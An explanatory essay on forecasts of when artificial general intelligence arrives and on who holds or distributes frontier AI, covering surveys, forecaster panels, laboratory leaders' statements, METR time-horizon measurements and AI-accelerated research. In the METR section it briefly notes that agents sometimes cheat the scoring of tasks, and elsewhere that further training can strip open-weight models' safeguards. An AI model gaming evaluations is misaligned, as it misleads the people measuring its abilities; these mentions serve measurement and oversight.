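# How Long Until Artificial General Intelligence, and Who Should Hold Frontier AI Until Then

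## What AGI timelines are and what it means to distribute AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and published timelines range from 2027 to the second half of this century. A few companies build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Those companies and the governments that regulate them decide who else may use the models, on what terms, and whether anyone outside gets a copy. Distributing AI means spreading its capabilities more widely, whether by publishing models, selling access, or sharing computing power or ownership.

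The argument over how the date of AGI should affect the distribution of AI is about as old as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind wrote to Elon Musk, one of its founders, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to a blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?". The post argued that if AI at some point improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied to this argument in an email that the newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026), in *Steve Jobs and hiring*, reprinted from the court documents in Musk v. Altman.

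Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still wanted to share everything in the short and possibly the medium term, because that helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the key lines of this exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. Others argue the opposite, that if AGI is only a few years away, AI should spread widely now, before a few companies or governments have it to themselves.

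### Definitions and the dates they give

Both inferences depend on when AGI will arrive, which depends on what counts as AGI. According to the evaluation group METR, the term goes back at least to 1997, when a text on international security applied it to systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a loose test of economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

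*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by cognitive ability, as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper warns that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still forget everything it learned on the job. It also doesn't present the score as a predictor of automation. It lists two separate milestones that might come before or after AGI: "Recursive AI", which runs the whole of AI research without people, and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better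 and more cheaply.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter economic test. It defines AGI for its panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Because the system must be commercially available, a company that built one and kept it in-house would not have produced AGI by this standard, so a decision to hold AI back would itself postpone the date.

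The same forecaster, using the same evidence, can give timelines that differ by years depending on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives even odds by 2028 for "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

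The largest known gap is harder to explain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The equivalent date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but that misreads the question, which included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The intuition that one's own job is different may explain the gap, since respondents to the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one.

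80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI both too strictly and too loosely. The site's definition includes robotics, a lagging field, but not the ability to carry out long projects, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

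### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. First, a system with the capability is developed, and probably exists only inside the company that built it. Second, people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Third, productivity, employment, national security or relations between states measurably change. AI researchers usually forecast when the system will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be correct.

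Precedents for the time in between differ widely. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after it first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But the electricity figure measures output and the ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product, so the comparison shows that deployment can be fast but not how quickly transformation follows.

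In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable to ubiquitous in offices. AI might spread faster because it can provide its own IT support and train its own users, or slower because of regulation. Alexander's median estimate is that AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in most fields will arrive about four years after AGI. If so, far stronger AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

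Distribution policy mainly affects the period between a system's creation and its deployment, when the developer can still choose who gets it. Some dangers arise before that choice. Sarma and colleagues observe that systems short of AGI under any definition may pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biology, and that such capabilities can matter before wide deployment. People planning for job losses can watch the labour market and adjust, but those planning for a new kind of cyberattack have to watch what models can do.

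### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A careful forecaster estimates the probability that AGI will arrive in each future year, rather than naming one year. Adding up these probabilities from the present to a given year gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which this total reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. The mode is the most likely year. AGI forecasts are nearly always lopsided, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later years, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could easily be decades away.

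In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

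When Ord wrote in March 2026, a fair one-number summary of the time until AGI was "four years". Most listeners would take that to mean three to five years, and would miss both the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives within a year and the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25. Similarly, a planner who took "AGI in five years" literally would not prepare for AGI arriving next year or in the 2040s.

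Ord also divides Kokotajlo's probability among American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without such a system and nothing else changes the forecast, the remaining 72% is rescaled to 100%, and the next term's share rises to 35/72, or about 49%. Those years without such a system would be some evidence against the original forecast, but they would not refute it.

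Another trap is the word "if". The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. To get the plain probability of AGI by 2050, one multiplies: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. So even odds come some time after 2050, although the institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast. (The figures are medians of separate answers, so the multiplication is only approximate.)

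### What people hand over when they distribute AI

Calls to "distribute AI" can refer to quite different transfers, and the giver can reverse some of them far more easily than others.

| Form | What the receiver gets | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model's trained parameters, to run, copy and modify | No |
| Paid access | The work of a model that stays on the company's servers | Yes, though users keep what they have already made or learned |
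| Staged release | Early access for selected users, such as defenders of computer networks; access for others later or with safeguards | Yes, unless a stage includes the weights |
| Chips and computing power | The means to run or train models of the receiver's choice | Rented computing, yes. Chips already sold, hardly, though the seller can stop further deliveries |
| Ownership of the proceeds | Money or shares, with or without any use of the model | Money already paid, no. Promises of future income depend on law and contract |

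Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Further training on new data can remove the model's safeguards at little cost, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

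Developers have to remove anything they want to withhold before release, because they can't correct copies that others have already downloaded. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that on 23 October the company was selling access to the model and promising the weights by 4 November. Moonshot could still have changed its mind during those twelve days.

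Having a model's weights is not enough to run it. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the model's 2.8 trillion parameters at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too large for practically any single consumer machine. At first, the weights are therefore of most use to people who own or rent serious hardware, the same condition Sutskever attached to his villain in 2016. This barrier does not last, because models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models* by the research organisation Epoch AI.

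Sharing the proceeds of AI is different from sharing the technology. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older statement, lists how to distribute the benefits and how to share access as separate questions. The OpenAI charter commits the company to "broadly distributed benefits" but also states that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce what it publishes. These positions are compatible because a citizen could receive a dividend from AI without ever using it. Someone who uses a chatbot all day may likewise own no part of the company that runs it.

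### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

The strongest public models belong to three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders' measurements of the distance to "the frontier" are based only on the models these companies have chosen to sell.

Open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier, and the best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, though Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Anyone with the hardware can keep a copy of these models for good, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government later decides.

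More than a billion people use AI, most of them through an app or an account. They have access to a model but no control over it. The company that runs it sets the price, decides which requests the model will refuse, and can replace or withdraw the model without asking them.

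## What surveys, forecasting crowds and laboratory leaders expect

Most published dates for AGI are people's judgements. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and the heads of AI companies have all given a year or a probability when asked, and their dates range from next year to the twenty-second century.

### AI researchers

The longest record comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts, the research project she runs, describes the method in its *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and told them only that the topic was "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, which is ordinary for a survey this large, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. Grace found that people who took their first degree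 in Asia responded less often than average, and that those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner. With equal response rates, the survey would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities for each year. The average can describe a view nobody holds. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave 10%, the survey would report a 50% chance by 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst must make judgement calls in both the fitting and the averaging.

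In October 2023 this procedure gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round, so nearly all the change came in the year that included ChatGPT's launch. Still, 2047 is similar to what experts expected a decade earlier. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013 whose median answer put even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" at around 2040 to 2050.

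The next round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these respondents answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### How the wording moves the date

The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, so it isn't a quirk of one sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* leaves the cause open but lists differences between the two questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone worried about a major war might have given a date decades later when asked about occupations. The people asked about occupations first had to name a job that would be among the last to be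 automated, so they had the hardest case they could think of in mind when they dated full automation.

Other answers in the same survey give some reason to prefer the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. At that pace, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years they gave for all tasks and far less than the 93 years they gave for all occupations. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

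But the respondents' answers are too inconsistent to settle the question. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043. That is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, since "every task" includes the tasks of AI researchers.

The format of the question also affects the answer, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied probabilities. The others received fixed probabilities and supplied years. The first group gave even odds of machines doing every task within 34 years, and the second gave even odds within 17. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Since both rounds mixed the two formats, the shift still reflects a change in opinion. The 2047 date is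 much less reliable, because a survey using only one format would have produced a date near 2040 or near 2057.

### Expert panels and forecasting crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel consists of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts' conditional median of 2050 comes from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

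The unconditional dates are later. The unconditional probability reaches 25% when the conditional probability reaches about 31% (0.25 ÷ 0.8), which happens in about 2042 on a straight line between the experts' lower quartile and their median. The same method gives an unconditional probability of 50% in the late 2050s.

The institute asked whether, and when, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would exist. A panellist who expects colleagues to argue for years over whether it has arrived should therefore give a later date than they would for the technology itself. It is also somewhat unclear which definition of AGI the panellists were using, because the institute's post gives two. The main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional and limits the cost, while a footnote describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of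 non-physical tasks, with no cost limit.

This demanding definition probably explains much of LEAP's late date. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Still, many of the experts apparently think AI could remake society without passing the institute's test. The median expert also expected that by 2030, two decades before AGI, AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters expected AI to reach that level by 2028.

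The panel's later waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave, which dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth, which dealt with health, wealth and happiness.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who chooses to take part, and its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away, but in the year before February 2026 the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which would tend to make their dates earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters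 in general.

In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same four conditions as Metaculus's and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while the Metaculus crowd's 25% date is 2026. Some of that difference comes from timing, since the 33 answered before ChatGPT's release. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful superforecasters who follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety had both newer evidence and a stronger interest in AI, so we can't tell which contributed more to its much earlier date. New evidence alone has not led all superforecasters to expect AGI in the 2030s. LEAP's median is 2047, although its test is also harder to meet.

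### Laboratory leaders

Leaders of the top laboratories give the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026), published on 21 October. Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. Part of this cut is due to the time that passed between the two statements. If he made the first at the start of the year, his range has moved from early 2029 to early 2031 to late 2028 to late 2029. The latest date is now more than a year earlier, but the earliest has moved by only a few months.

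Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower bar, and on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%. If his earlier estimate of the wait between minimal and full AGI still holds, Legg expects full AGI in the early 2030s at the soonest, which is later than Hassabis expects a very similar system. They co-founded DeepMind and presumably know much the same things about its models.

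OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly set a target like this with only a moderate chance of meeting it. The target is also narrower than AGI, since a system could do AI research very well and still do accounting or legal work poorly.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted this with LEAP's far more cautious results.

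Laboratory leaders have an interest in predicting short timelines, because a company that seems about to build AGI can raise money and recruit more easily than one that might build it in 2050. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, denies that the alarm inside these companies is for show. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives use milder words with the press.

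Coxon is probably right that many insiders mean what they say, but they can still be a biased sample, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff may know something that academics don't, or the laboratories may hire people who already expect such growth, and the interviews are consistent with either explanation.

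The best argument for listening to the leaders is that they see the next generation of models before anyone else, which gives them an advantage in short-term forecasts. A model that will go on sale in six months is good evidence about next year, but weaker evidence about whether the remaining obstacles will be overcome by 2030. The leaders' private knowledge has also usually become public by the time a longer forecast comes due. The recent record fits this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

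### The forecasts side by side

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | A system meeting Metaculus's four conditions, which include robotics | 25% by 2048 |
| 1,714 published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| 774 published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
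| Metaculus (nearly 2,000 responses) | February 2026 | A system meeting the same four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts (at least 264 people, counting the superforecasters) | April to May 2026 | Agreement by most of the panel that a commercial system outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
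| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | An agent that does the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently and were made at different times. The 2023 survey is three years old, so it would be a mistake to quote 2047 as what AI researchers think now. But LEAP's experts and Hassabis answered within six months of each other, and their answers differ by about two decades. LEAP's stricter test can explain only part of that gap. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve and whose judgement deserves more weight.

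Forecasters have also recently moved their dates both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same event, when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and the Metaculus community. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

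Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods: surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But the human forecasters are not very independent. They watch the same product launches and read one another's forecasts, so a single impressive model can shift all their forecasts at once. FutureSearch describes the swings this way, with dates moving earlier in the era of ChatGPT, later while xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini held attention, and earlier again with Anthropic's progress in 2026.

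Forecasts have been getting shorter, but a consistent forecaster can't assume that her next one will be shorter still. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance today but is sure she will say 60% next year, whatever happens. Then she already believes 60% and should say so now. The FutureSearch post accepts this rule, though its author admits to feeling that he or she knows which way the next revision will go.

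## Forecasts from measured trends and from the automation of AI research

Forecasters can also work from measurements. Some extend the trend in what AI systems can do, and others estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research and calculate where that leads. Both methods still depend on judgement, but forecasters state their judgements as assumptions, so a reader can change one and see how far the forecast date moves.

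### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, which measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts the task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

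METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and T is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve stands at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

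### The doubling calculation

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, reported that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

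where H0 is today's horizon. Turned round, the time needed to reach a horizon H is t = d × log2(H/H0). A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings.

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months, around September 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
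| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

The seven-month column uses the older, slower pace. In January, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), still considered a doubling every six to seven months the long-run trend. At that pace, the horizon would reach one work-month in 2030.

The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. The 27-hour estimate could easily be wrong. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor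 of 2.3. At the current pace, that would move the dates by only about four months. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months would delay the work-year horizon by 21 months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

### Why no particular horizon equals AGI

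People can, in principle, work on projects of any length, so an AI that could do everything they do would have an infinite time horizon. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If AGI is coming, the doublings must therefore get faster at some point.

How much faster makes an enormous difference. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. If each takes only 5% less, the total is 72 months, and with no shortening the horizon stays finite for ever. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably separate these cases. The METR author notes that changing the corresponding assumption in one prominent forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, moves the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. (An Automated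 Coder is an AI that a leading company would sooner keep than its human programmers.)

It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, but METR's tasks were self-contained and involved no repeated exchanges with a person. Its data therefore could not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

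Most of the tasks concern software, and horizons in other domains can be far shorter. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, screen use would trail software by roughly 19 to 24 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

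Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than a real job. They have clear success criteria, and the people METR times start without background knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. Its researchers also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. A 50% success rate is little use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, and some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

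A horizon of one work month would therefore be strong evidence that AI can do long programming tasks, but it wouldn't show that AI can do most cognitive work.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Programming skill still matters most for a second kind of forecast, because AI companies can use it to build better AI. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power needed for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model, which restarts the loop. Progress accelerates if each round brings a larger or quicker improvement than the last, and slows if the gains shrink.

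Some of the speed-up is lost at each stage. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster. Work that took ten days now takes five and a half, so researchers are about 1.8 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a cap. In this example, even instant coding would only double output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his wider analysis.

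The researchers must then test their ideas, which takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery in a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) rises with the square root of labour, so 1.8 times the labour produces discoveries about 1.35 times as fast. AI also improves through larger training runs, not just better algorithms. If each has supplied half of past progress and only the algorithms speed up, the overall rate is (1.35 + 1)/2, or about 1.17 times what it was. Under these assumptions, coding ten times faster makes AI progress only 17% faster.

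### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR tried to measure this feedback inside a frontier company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

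The published evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a benchmark scale that Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

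Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its staff saw the material, so their guess deserves much more weight than an outsider's. But it is still a guess, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

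*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) runs the calculation above in reverse to estimate how much AI must be speeding up research labour at Anthropic if the estimate is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. For overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses 2 to 3. Squaring that range implies that research labour is four to nine times as fast. She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

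Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is far better than hiring nine more people per researcher. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but only a rough check, because Cotra's tenfold figure depends on the assumed square root and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

However, Bot Mutiny also cites METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". So the acceleration, if AI is causing it, comes from people working with AI. Forecasts of full automation have to assume that AI will soon take over the parts that people still do.

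### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took that step five days after METR published. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

The main input is METR's estimate. The group converts "twice as fast, about 80% of it due to AI" into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. This fits attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. METR's uncertainty matters much more, because the same conversion gives about 1.2 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and 2.4 if it is three times as fast.

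The group then uses several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and judging research directions, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
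| Speed-up per ECI point | The growing amount of research speed-up that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress that accelerates without faster growth in computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these are simple extrapolations that leave out further acceleration from automation, but the AI Futures Model includes it. It simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over coding and research decisions and how much that speeds up the next generation. For the November update, the group kept only the futures in which AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026.

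Every author concludes from all this that SAR will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance of AI beating top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume in both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development, although they call for a pause. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

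The methods share much of their evidence, so the closeness of their dates is weaker evidence than it appears. Several rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about automation, and the filtered model relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early.

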